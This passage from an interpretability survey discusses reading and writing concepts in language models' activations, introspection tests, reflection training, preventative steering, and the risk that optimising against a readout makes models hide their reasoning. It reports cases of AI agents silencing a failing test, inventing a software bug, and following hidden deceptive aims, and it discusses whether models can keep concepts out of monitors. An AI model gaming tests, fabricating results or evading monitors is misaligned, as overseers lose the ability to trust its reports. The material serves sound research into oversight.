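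Comparisons between lenses also show that a lens can be good for reading without being equally good for writing. Gurnee and colleagues made swaps with the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. All three changed some answers, but the Jacobian lens did so substantially more often on all three sizes of Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes somewhat too far in describing the logit lens and the tuned lens as decoding tools that largely lack a use in intervention. On the two-step questions, the Jacobian lens was modestly better than the logit lens for reading, yet ablating its vectors changed the model's output about twice as much. The tuned lens, which is best at predicting the next token, had no such advantage when used to change the answer.

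Even two versions of the same lens can differ in this way. Gurnee and colleagues computed the Jacobian with the attention pattern held fixed, so that changing an activation could alter what the model copied between positions but not which positions it attended to. Ablating this version's vectors could have a larger effect, but the ordinary version was slightly better at finding hidden steps.

Words that span several tokens are hard to write as well as to read. Swapping the J-lens vector for the fragment "tch" with the one for "beeth" failed to turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven. Gurnee and colleagues built a regression-like lens for such words, and swapping with it changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. On single-token words, this lens was slightly worse than the J-lens at reading and somewhat better at swapping in one set of questions,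 while the reverse was true in another set.

The best layers for writing a concept depend on what the model is doing with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the last part of the workspace band made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Ablating it in the first part had little effect when the model was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The early representation seems to help the model suppress the word, so removing a concept there can make the model mention it more.

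Wang and Reid found that the best places to read and to write concepts differ in Ouro-2.6B, an open model that runs the same 48 layers four times. When the model was given a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, "Italy" appeared in the readout by the second pass. Yet in the 192 trials that used one swap for many questions, editing only the second pass succeeded 21 percent of the time, against 38 percent when they held the edit through all the remaining passes. In the failed trials, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of the second pass and then fell to 44, while the original answer returned to first place. Ablating a single concept in the second pass left all 42 previously correct answers intact, because the later passes recomputed the concept. Most of the answers failed only when Wang and Reid removed ten directions at once, which left 6 of the 42 correct.

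## What instructions and the model itself put into the workspace

Swaps and ablations require access to a model's weights, but anyone who can send a model text can also change its workspace. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with the copying task in which Claude had to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The copy gives no sign of the instruction, so only the model's internal states can show whether the model followed it.

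The researchers read the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. Some layers showed "thinking" and "imagine", which describe the mental task. In the last layers, the readout changed to "edly", the next piece of the word the model was copying.

Another instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same position, the readout went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". Holding a concept in mind and solving this problem can compete for space. When the model had to do both at once, the two rarely appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the top five in 72 percent of trials instead of 95 percent. By contrast, two unrelated concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

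### Instructing, mentioning and forbidding

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect over many trials by comparing instructions to think about a concept, instructions to ignore it, and no instruction. For concepts and arithmetic, they counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at least once across all layers and positions. Almost no trials were positive without an instruction. When the model was told to think about the target, a substantial share were positive, and the share was higher in larger models. When it was told to ignore the target, the share was much lower but still above zero.

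Telling a model to ignore something therefore puts some of it into the workspace. Wegner and colleagues reported a similar effect in people in 1987, finding that an instruction not to think about a white bear can make the thought more prominent. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) starts from that study.

The near-zero baseline exaggerates the effect of instructing the model to think about a concept, because the baseline prompts don't name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues also tried prompts that mention the concept without any instruction. The concept then appeared in the readout in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. Forbidding the thought left the rate about the same as a mention alone. Only describing the concept as irrelevant brought the rate well below that of a mention, and it did so in every model they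 tested. Most of the increase over the baseline is therefore priming, and the best evidence of control is the decrease when the concept is described as irrelevant.

In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. On Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true count ranged from 14 to 56 percent, depending on how the researchers phrased the request.

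### How a question changes the readout

A prompt can also change the workspace without telling the model what to think about. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude one of two tasks, then showed it the same passage. One task was to give the next word, which Claude can only get right by using some property of the text, such as its tense. The other was to name that property.

In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the question asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When the question asked for the part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and the readout showed related words at three positions in the passage. Passages that tested tense, dialect, register and tone gave similar results. The model's predictions fit the property under both questions, but the property's name entered the workspace mainly when the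 model had to say it.

A further experiment tested whether instructions also change how the model represents a text outside J-space. The researchers told the model, for example, to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. They then measured how strongly "python" appeared in the lens and how strongly a probe for Python code responded with its J-space component removed. Across four kinds of property, such instructions typically strengthened the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but shifted the probe's reading by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property shifted the probe's reading by three to six.

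Conversely, a real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. So "python" in a readout can mean that the code is Python or that someone asked the model to imagine it, and the absence of "past" does not mean that the model failed to detect the tense.

### Failed suppression

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at what else appears in the workspace when a model fails to suppress a thought. They used 30 famous names and 10 common nouns as concepts. They told a post-trained Claude model and its base model (the same network before post-training) either to think or not to think about each concept while copying a sentence. Both models always copied the sentence perfectly. The concept reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in nearly every trial, whatever the instruction.

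When the post-trained model was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, its readout contained both "bridge" and "damn". Across all 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the readout's top five in 93 percent of these suppression trials, and "damn" in 82 percent. In the base model, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

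Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model monitors its own thoughts and registers its failure to control them. They point out that they have not shown that the failure causes these words to appear. The instruction alone might be enough, since text that forbids a thought often goes on to describe someone failing to suppress it. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations because suppression almost never succeeded, which left few successful trials for comparison.

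### Testing whether a model detects an injected concept

The suppression study looked for self-monitoring in the readout. Other researchers ask the model directly whether it detects a change they have made to its activations. Most of this work builds on the protocol in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he injected nothing, and in the others he added a concept vector made from "Tell me about [word]" requests. Gurnee and colleagues later made their vectors the same way.

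A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at a suitable strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often gave false alarms, and no base model named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus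 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted the protocol to the Jacobian lens (J-lens). They started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then looked at which word it would give next. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model takes its answer from whatever is in the workspace at that point. To test this, they added the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", throughout the user's message. In most trials the model then named the injected word, and "lightning" did not appear elsewhere in its answer.

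They then switched off what they call broadcast heads, the 1 percent of attention heads in the workspace layers that specialise in passing J-lens vectors along the text. The rate at which the model reported the injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower it. The effect was fairly specific, since removing the broadcast heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5 percent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

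The model's report therefore depends on heads that carry the concept from the question to the answer. But because the researchers supplied the "yes", this version tests only whether the model can name the concept. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* notes the same limit in its own version, which also supplied the "yes". Mamba-3 ranked the injected word first for 49 of 101 concepts, and Nemotron for 93 of 99.

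### Detection that ordinary answers miss

A model's answers can understate what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and later asked the model about them. It normally denied the injection, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document also increased the information the model's answers carried about which of nine concepts had been injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common.

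Training has a larger effect. *Steering Awareness* (2025) showed that fine-tuning can teach much smaller models to detect steering reliably. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the best results in that study were 95.5 percent for detection and 71.2 percent for naming the concept, on concepts absent from the training data and with no false alarms. In the fine-tuned models, successive layers turned the injected vectors towards one shared direction that signals detection. This could explain why detecting an injection is easier than naming its content.

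### What a correct report shows

Lindsey counts a correct answer as introspection only if the answer depends causally on the internal state, the model does not infer the state from its own output, and the model represents the fact that it is in that state. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly distinguishes "first-order leakage", where a disturbance spreads through the network until it alters the answer, from "second-order access", where one part of the network reads the state of another. Both models it tested scored exactly at chance.

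The simplest form of leakage is a general push towards "yes". Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is normally "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) ran a similar check, with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and did find an increase. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" was almost identical for the detection question and the unrelated questions (correlation 0.999), so the apparent detection in that experiment was entirely a bias towards answering "yes".

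Even without such a bias, a model might only be detecting that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B roughly matched Lindsey's pattern on his original two kinds of trial, but they also classified many of the new trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

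Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test cannot establish introspection, but they do not claim that models lack it. They also note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where a disturbance came from. Their result therefore counts mainly against the claim that models recognize interventions on their activations as interventions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the protocol with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. It questions a different part of the claim, arguing that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

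In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of nine sentences they had disturbed, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. They tested published checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model. Early in training, a linear probe on the model's activations identified the right sentence in 98.3 percent of trials, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1 percent). In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1 percent of trials and the model in 89.6 percent. When the researchers disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

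Some of this information exists before any training. In networks with random weights, a probe placed just after the list of sentences found the disturbed one in 31.5 percent of trials, compared with 11.5 percent without a disturbance. So even without a general ability to inspect its own computation, a model can learn to report a trace that its architecture already carries forward.

Injections are also unlike anything that happens to a model in normal use. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead studied reports about preferences that a model had learned. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters according to hidden numerical preferences, but never to describe those preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the choices already matched the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the model's descriptions of its choices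 were poor (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 for the choices and 0.83 for the descriptions.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. In the models that gave more accurate descriptions, choosing and describing relied on more similar sets of internal components, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the other models. This similarity is better evidence than a correct answer alone that a report comes from the state it describes, although the task was narrow.

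### How much control a model has over its readout

A readout is independent evidence about a model only to the extent that neither the model nor the person writing its prompts can change the readout without changing what it is supposed to reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept appears in the readout 80 percent of the time when the model is using it and 10 percent of the time when it is not. Finding the concept then multiplies the odds that the model is using it by 8, and failing to find it divides them by 4.5. If the model could use the concept while letting it appear only 30 percent of the time, failing to find it would divide the odds by less than 1.3. If a prompt made the concept appear 80 percent of the time even when the model was not using it, finding it would not change the odds.

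The copying experiments show that prompts can easily put irrelevant concepts into the workspace. Evidence that models can keep concepts out is weaker. Lindsey found that when told not to think about a word, every Claude model he tested represented it less strongly than when told to think about it, but more strongly than when given no instruction.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a similar copying task on 25 open models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They measured the average strength of a concept's direction in the activations over the copied sentence. When told to suppress a concept, most models could lower it to about the level it has with no instruction, but generally no further. This looks more successful than the suppression in Claude, perhaps because the average can be low even when the concept ranks first in the lens at one position.

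Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control). The measures included raising and lowering a concept, grading its strength, and confining it to one part of the sentence or to one layer. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scoring highest. In most families, newer models scored lower than older ones. No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer. In two open models followed through training, scores were between 0.09 and 0.23 early on and rose to about 0.4, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

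On simple tasks, several kinds of monitor, including the Jacobian lens, were also much less likely to detect a concept when models were told to suppress it than when they were told to think about it. The monitors may still have been working correctly, because the models had no use for the concept while copying and may have barely represented it.

Keeping a concept out of the readout while relying on it is a harder test. Removing most of the workspace badly damaged Claude's performance on two-step questions, so hiding a concept needed for such reasoning would probably hurt performance too. But Claude used tense and parts of speech correctly while their names did not appear in the readout. How easily a model could hide something may therefore depend on whether the task needs the workspace.

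## Writing by training: how fine-tuning changes the workspace

An instruction affects the workspace only while it is in the prompt. Training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Training can also change the workspace unintentionally.

### What ordinary post-training changes

Post-training targets a model's answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) examines how it affects the workspace by comparing a production Claude model with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports having taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol), a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and writes "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the lens readout for the post-trained model showed "safe", "safely" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous"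 and "WARNING" for the larger one. The readout for the base model showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

The two models went on to give similar answers, so they differ mainly in when the assessment becomes readable. A base model has to predict the user's next word, and representing the user's situation at that point helps it do so. A post-trained model only has to write the Assistant's side of the conversation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it therefore reuses the positions in the user's message to prepare its reply.

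They found the same pattern in small sets of prompts designed to provoke a reaction. In nine of these prompts, the user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Once the reply began, words such as "sorry" and "grief" were at the top of the readout in both models. While the models were still processing the message, these words were at or near the top more often in the post-trained model.

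Post-training also added reactions to the model's own behaviour. The researchers told Claude to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a demon, and read the lens at the marker that opens its turn. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked high there, but not when Claude was playing itself, and never in the base model. In another test, they started Claude's answer with the option it had earlier rejected, for instance on whether to improve animal welfare or keep food costs low. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, though Claude still argued for that option in 88 percent of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or a choice that plainly didn't fit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3 percent of the time.

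These comparisons use short lists of words that the researchers chose, and they don't identify which stage of post-training is responsible. They still matter for monitoring a model with the lens. An alarm that checks the lens readout over the user's message for danger words would go off much more often after post-training, although the model's answers had barely changed. Anyone using the alarm would have to measure its error rates again, even though nobody had trained the model on the readout.

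### Training a model on reflections nobody will ask for

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it reasons in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took ten thousand task prompts from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 began each task, and they cut off its transcript at a random turn. In some transcripts, the model had already done something undesirable. In one, it had silenced a failing test by replacing a form's save function with a line that only returned "False". In others, it might have been about to do something undesirable. The rest were a random sample.

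At the cut, the researchers added a short question from the user, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and had Haiku 4.5 write the reflection it would be trained on. They showed it twenty principles drawn from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked for two to four paragraphs that applied the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They left the principles out of the training examples, which contained only the transcript $x$, the question $q$ and the reflection $r$.

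Finally, they fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to predict the reflection, one token $r_i$ at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, q, r_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The loss doesn't score what the model did in the transcript $x$ or what it should have done next. Training can still change how the model processes $x$, because the model uses the same weights to read $x$ and to predict the reflection $r$, and it attends to its activations on $x$ when it predicts $r$. If those activations already contain "honest", $r$ is easier to predict.

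Related methods write principles into a model more directly than reflection training does. Deliberative alignment, for example, uses written principles to produce the answers a model trains on, or has the model reason about those principles before it answers. Reflection training, by contrast, provides no example of a good answer to the task itself.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. The first consists of 27 long transcripts in which an agent has looked for software bugs, found none, and invented one by editing the source code. The model has to continue from there and write a brief progress summary. The second consists of 100 role-plays in which the system prompt gives the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. A user then asks an innocent question. Another language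 model graded five responses per case from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

| Model | Fabrication benchmark | Deception benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, ethics concepts ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reflection-trained, ethics concepts ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, the trained model more often admitted that the bug was invented, whereas the original model had left this for a careful reader to work out. On the second, it more often refused the hidden instruction and told the user about it. The first benchmark is a weaker test of the prediction because asking for a progress summary is fairly close to asking the model to reflect. Its transcript also already contains the fabrication, so it measures only whether the model admits to it. The role-plays in the second benchmark look much less like the training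 examples, and the improvement there was larger.

### How much of the improvement runs through the workspace

Before the trained model had written anything, its readout on these prompts contained more words such as "ethical", "honestly", "truth" and "transparent" than the original model's. To test whether these concepts caused the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues took the words whose readings had risen most, kept those related to ethics and reflection (176 for the fabrication benchmark and 63 for the deception benchmark), and ablated their J-lens vectors throughout the workspace layers. The last two rows of the table show the results.

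On the fabrication benchmark, the ablation did not change the original model's score, but it moved the trained model's score almost back to its level before training. This reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03.

The deception benchmark is harder to interpret. Ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, reversing a little over half of the improvement from training. But it also made the original model more deceptive, raising its score by 0.10, so some of the trained model's rise probably comes from removing ethical concepts that the model had before training. With the concepts ablated in both models, the trained model still scores 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower without ablation. On that comparison, about three quarters of its advantage does not depend on the ablated concepts.

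The researchers offer two explanations for what remains. It may run through workspace concepts missing from their list, or through changes that the lens doesn't capture at these layers. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but the difference matters for oversight. If the list was too short, a better one would show the rest of what training did. If the lens missed the changes, training on reflections altered the model's behaviour partly by a route that the readout doesn't show.

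Neel Nanda's doubt about ablations followed by long written answers applies here too, because an admission of dishonesty needs words such as "honest" and "transparent". The original model's unchanged score on the fabrication benchmark only partly answers this doubt, because that model made fewer outright admissions, so the ablation had fewer to remove. A test in which the model acts honestly or dishonestly without writing about it, for example by choosing whether to submit the invented bug, would avoid the problem.

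### Doing, saying and being read

Training can score what a model does, what it would say if asked, or what an interpretability tool measures inside it. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning on completed tasks both score what the model does. Reflection training scores what the model would say if asked. Penalizing the model whenever a probe detects deception scores what the tool measures, and some researchers have trained models this way.

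Training on a measurement makes it less useful as a check on the result. Since the reflection loss did not depend on the Jacobian lens, seeing "honest" in the readout was evidence that the training had changed the workspace. If the loss had rewarded that word in the readout, seeing it would have shown only that the training had produced the word. A developer could easily weaken this check even without putting the lens in the loss. Running the training ten times and keeping the version with the most "honest" in its readout, for example, would still select for what the lens shows.

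Other researchers train models on what they say about themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model sees one of its own transcripts and answers yes or no to a claim about how an edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. The paper notes that if a much more capable model produces the data for such training, the improvement may come from imitating that model. This objection applies less to reflection training, because Haiku 4.5 wrote its own reflections.

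### The objection that the link could break

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *No Space Like J-Space*, called the result fascinating as a proof of concept but said the thought of using the method should cause alarm. He concedes that it is not quite what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", because the loss depends on what the model says and not on its internal states. But he thinks the method relies on a similar invariant, that what a model says about its thinking matches the thinking that drives its behaviour.

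According to Mowshowitz, the easiest way for a model to say the right things is at first to think them and report them, but under enough pressure it will learn to produce the words without the thoughts, or to have the thoughts without acting on them. He compares this to rewarding a person for reporting an ideal state of mind. If you push too hard, or are bad at spotting deception, the person starts lying to you, to themselves, or both. The damage would extend to the evidence that the workspace is worth reading, which depends on the same link between what a model can say and how it reasons. He also worries that a developer who trains a model this way will be tempted to train on the internals next.

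He still thinks there is probably a cooperative way to use the method, in which the model really accepts the principles, and he sees much less danger in uses outside alignment, such as training a model to bring an easily overlooked consideration to mind. A commenter on his post was harsher and compared the method to reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought. That comparison fits a penalty on the lens's output better than it fits reflection training, which never uses the lens as a score.

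The loss gives the objection some support. A model can get better at predicting the reflection by representing the concept of honesty during the task, or by doing so only once the question arrives, and the loss does not favour the first method. But the results show that Haiku 4.5 learned the first method at least in part, since its behaviour improved when no question came. This counts against the idea that training on self-description produces empty recitation by default.

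These results provide little evidence about heavy optimisation, which is Mowshowitz's worry, because the researchers fine-tuned on a fixed set of texts that the model had written itself. A model trained this way can't earn a higher score by finding reflections that please a grader, as it could under reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they don't know how broadly the method generalises, or whether it can implant anything more specific than a disposition to consider ethical principles in a certain kind of situation. Researchers could test the objection much more directly by rewarding the model for good reflections and continuing to train it well after its behaviour stops improving.

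### How to tell reflection from recitation

A model produced by such a run might only be reciting good reflections. The simplest sign would be that its reflections kept improving while its uninterrupted behaviour stayed the same or got worse. The readout could give an earlier sign, if ethical concepts appeared only after the reflection question and not while the model was working. The model might also represent the concepts throughout without using them, in which case ablating them would not change its behaviour.

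A more exacting test is whether a model's account of itself changes when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, ran one on Qwen3-8B. They trained it to explain how its answers depended on a cue in the prompt, such as a hint suggesting answer A to a multiple-choice question. The model had to state whether its answer would change if the cue were removed, and to what. The researchers took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training and never updated them. They also added a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for drifting away from the original behaviour:

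$$\mathcal{L} = \text{loss on explanations} + \lambda \cdot \text{drift from original behaviour}$$

Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted a little during training. A model that was only reciting would keep giving the explanations it had been trained on, which were now out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 percent of the time on questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgements of users' stories, and 63 percent on refusals. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the model giving them.

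Guo and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers and explanations were linked inside the network. They copied activations from one prompt into another, at one layer and position at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and how much it changed its explanation. The two effects were strongly correlated (0.89) in the model trained with the penalty, which suggests that answering and explaining use much of the same computation. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without it. Both models had learned to give plausible explanations, so a quick look at those explanations might not have revealed this difference.

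The same test for reflection training would check whether edits that make a progress report less honest also change the reflection the model would give at that point. The link may be weaker than in the better of the two Qwen models, because the reflection loss has no term that penalizes changes in behaviour. The comparison is limited, though, because Guo and colleagues wanted the model to describe its behaviour, while reflection training is meant to change it, and a strong penalty on drift would work against that. They also report evidence from varying the learning rate that similarity to the original behaviour is not the whole explanation.

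A small independent experiment shows another way reflection training can go wrong. The LessWrong post *Inoculate or reflect* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on conversations in which a user correctly works out a greatest common divisor and the assistant praises the answer. The model then agreed with incorrect users 52.23 percent of the time. Further training on reflections about what should matter in such exchanges reduced this to 1.78 percent, but the model now also disputed 54.3 percent of correct answers, up from 13.2 percent before any fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to disagree, which lowers the sycophancy score even if the model checks the arithmetic no better.

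The change did prove fairly robust to prompting and steering. When told to always agree with the user, the reflection-trained model agreed with wrong answers 37.4 percent of the time. A model trained with inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, did so 97.4 percent of the time. Steering towards sycophancy at layer 18 raised the rate from zero to 4 percent in the reflection-trained model and from zero to 46 percent in the inoculated one. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one artificial task, so it is mainly useful as a warning about measurement. The equivalent check for Haiku 4.5 would be to count false confessions in transcripts where the agent had invented nothing.

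### Steering a model while it learns

Researchers can also write to activations during training to influence what the weights learn. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). The obvious use is to subtract the vector when the model runs. Their "preventative steering" method instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so the model trains in a state that already has the unwanted trait.

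Steering during training works, if the usual explanation is right, because training changes the weights only as much as fitting the data requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a hallucination level of 2 and the training data fits a level of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning has to raise the level by 8. If steering supplies 6 of that, the change in the weights only has to supply 2, and the model ends up at 4 once the steering stops. If the data fits a level of 2, training changes the weights to cancel the added 6, and the model ends up below where it started.

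Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a task where the model learns something useful along with the unwanted trait. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. A model can't easily distinguish new facts from invented ones, so learning many of them could also teach it to hallucinate. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also increased hallucination. Preventative steering strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level left accuracy at 79 percent. Subtracting the vector from the finished model achieved the same reduction but left accuracy at 37 percent. Preventative steering also preserved MMLU scores, while subtraction lowered them substantially.

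During training on harmless medical data, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, below their starting levels, as expected from the arithmetic above. MMLU scores showed almost no drop.

However, MMLU doesn't measure safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the procedure on three open models and also measured how often they complied with harmful requests. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in the runs for each vector and model, except for Llama-3.1-8B, whose reported range across its runs was 58.0 to 62.9 percent. The models' answers stayed coherent. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 61.0 to 22.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3 to 4.4 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.2 to 6.3 percent on Qwen2.5-14B.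 Hallucination fell much less and stayed at 70 percent or above on every model.

A vector labelled "hallucination" therefore had more effect on refusals than on hallucination. This side effect was welcome, but part of it only restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. On the larger Qwen model, that rate did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42 to 59 percent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why Tang and colleagues found the traits themselves harder to suppress.

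The trait can also be supplied by an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They keep it attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task, then discard it. The model's initial errors on the task data were smaller with the first adapter attached, which supports the explanation that there was less left to learn. In one test, the task data was all French written in a letter-shifting cipher. Models trained with a trait-producing adapter learned to write plain French, which was not in the task data, but did not reliably learn the cipher.

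Across nine setups, suppressing the unwanted trait more strongly usually meant learning less of the wanted one. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods. The adapters appeared to do somewhat better, though the uncertainty was large. Inoculation prompting left backdoors, so prompts that resembled or even negated the training instruction could bring the unwanted trait back. The simplest version of the adapter left fewer and weaker backdoors.

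None of these methods trains on a readout, because the loss still depends only on the text. But preventative steering can change what a persona vector means. Training can cancel the added vector by making earlier layers produce less of it or later layers respond to it less. If later layers respond less, the same reading would go with a weaker trait than before. Anyone using one vector both to steer training and to monitor the finished model would have to measure its error rates again after training.

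## Why optimising against a readout can break it

None of the training methods described so far scores a model on its readout. A developer who finds "deceive" in a model's workspace may want to do exactly that, by penalising the word or by discarding the models that show it. Let $T$ be the property the developer cares about, such as how strongly a model is disposed to deceive, and let $R$ be the reading that is supposed to track it. Lower is better for both. The argument that this can go wrong has three premises:

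1. $R$ tracks $T$ imperfectly, so $R = T + E$, where $E$ is an error.
2. Some process favours models with a low $R$.
3. $R$ can fall because $T$ falls or because $E$ falls, and the process rewards both equally.

$R$ may therefore improve faster than $T$. It may even improve while $T$ stays the same or gets worse, which is obfuscation. The premises don't determine how much of the improvement in $R$ comes from $T$ and how much from $E$, and most of the disagreement is about this split.

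In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that heavy use of a social indicator corrupts both the indicator and the process it is meant to monitor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes the best-known wording of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's version is more worrying for interpretability, because it implies that optimising against a readout could change how a model thinks as well as what the tool shows.

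In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to reading a model's thoughts. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Steven Byrnes quotes him in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. "Interpretability-in-the-loop" training is any training in which an interpretability tool feeds into the loss or the reward. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Most Forbidden Technique" turns the warning into a rule that developers should train on a model's output, and never on how the model reached it or on the tool used to inspect that process.

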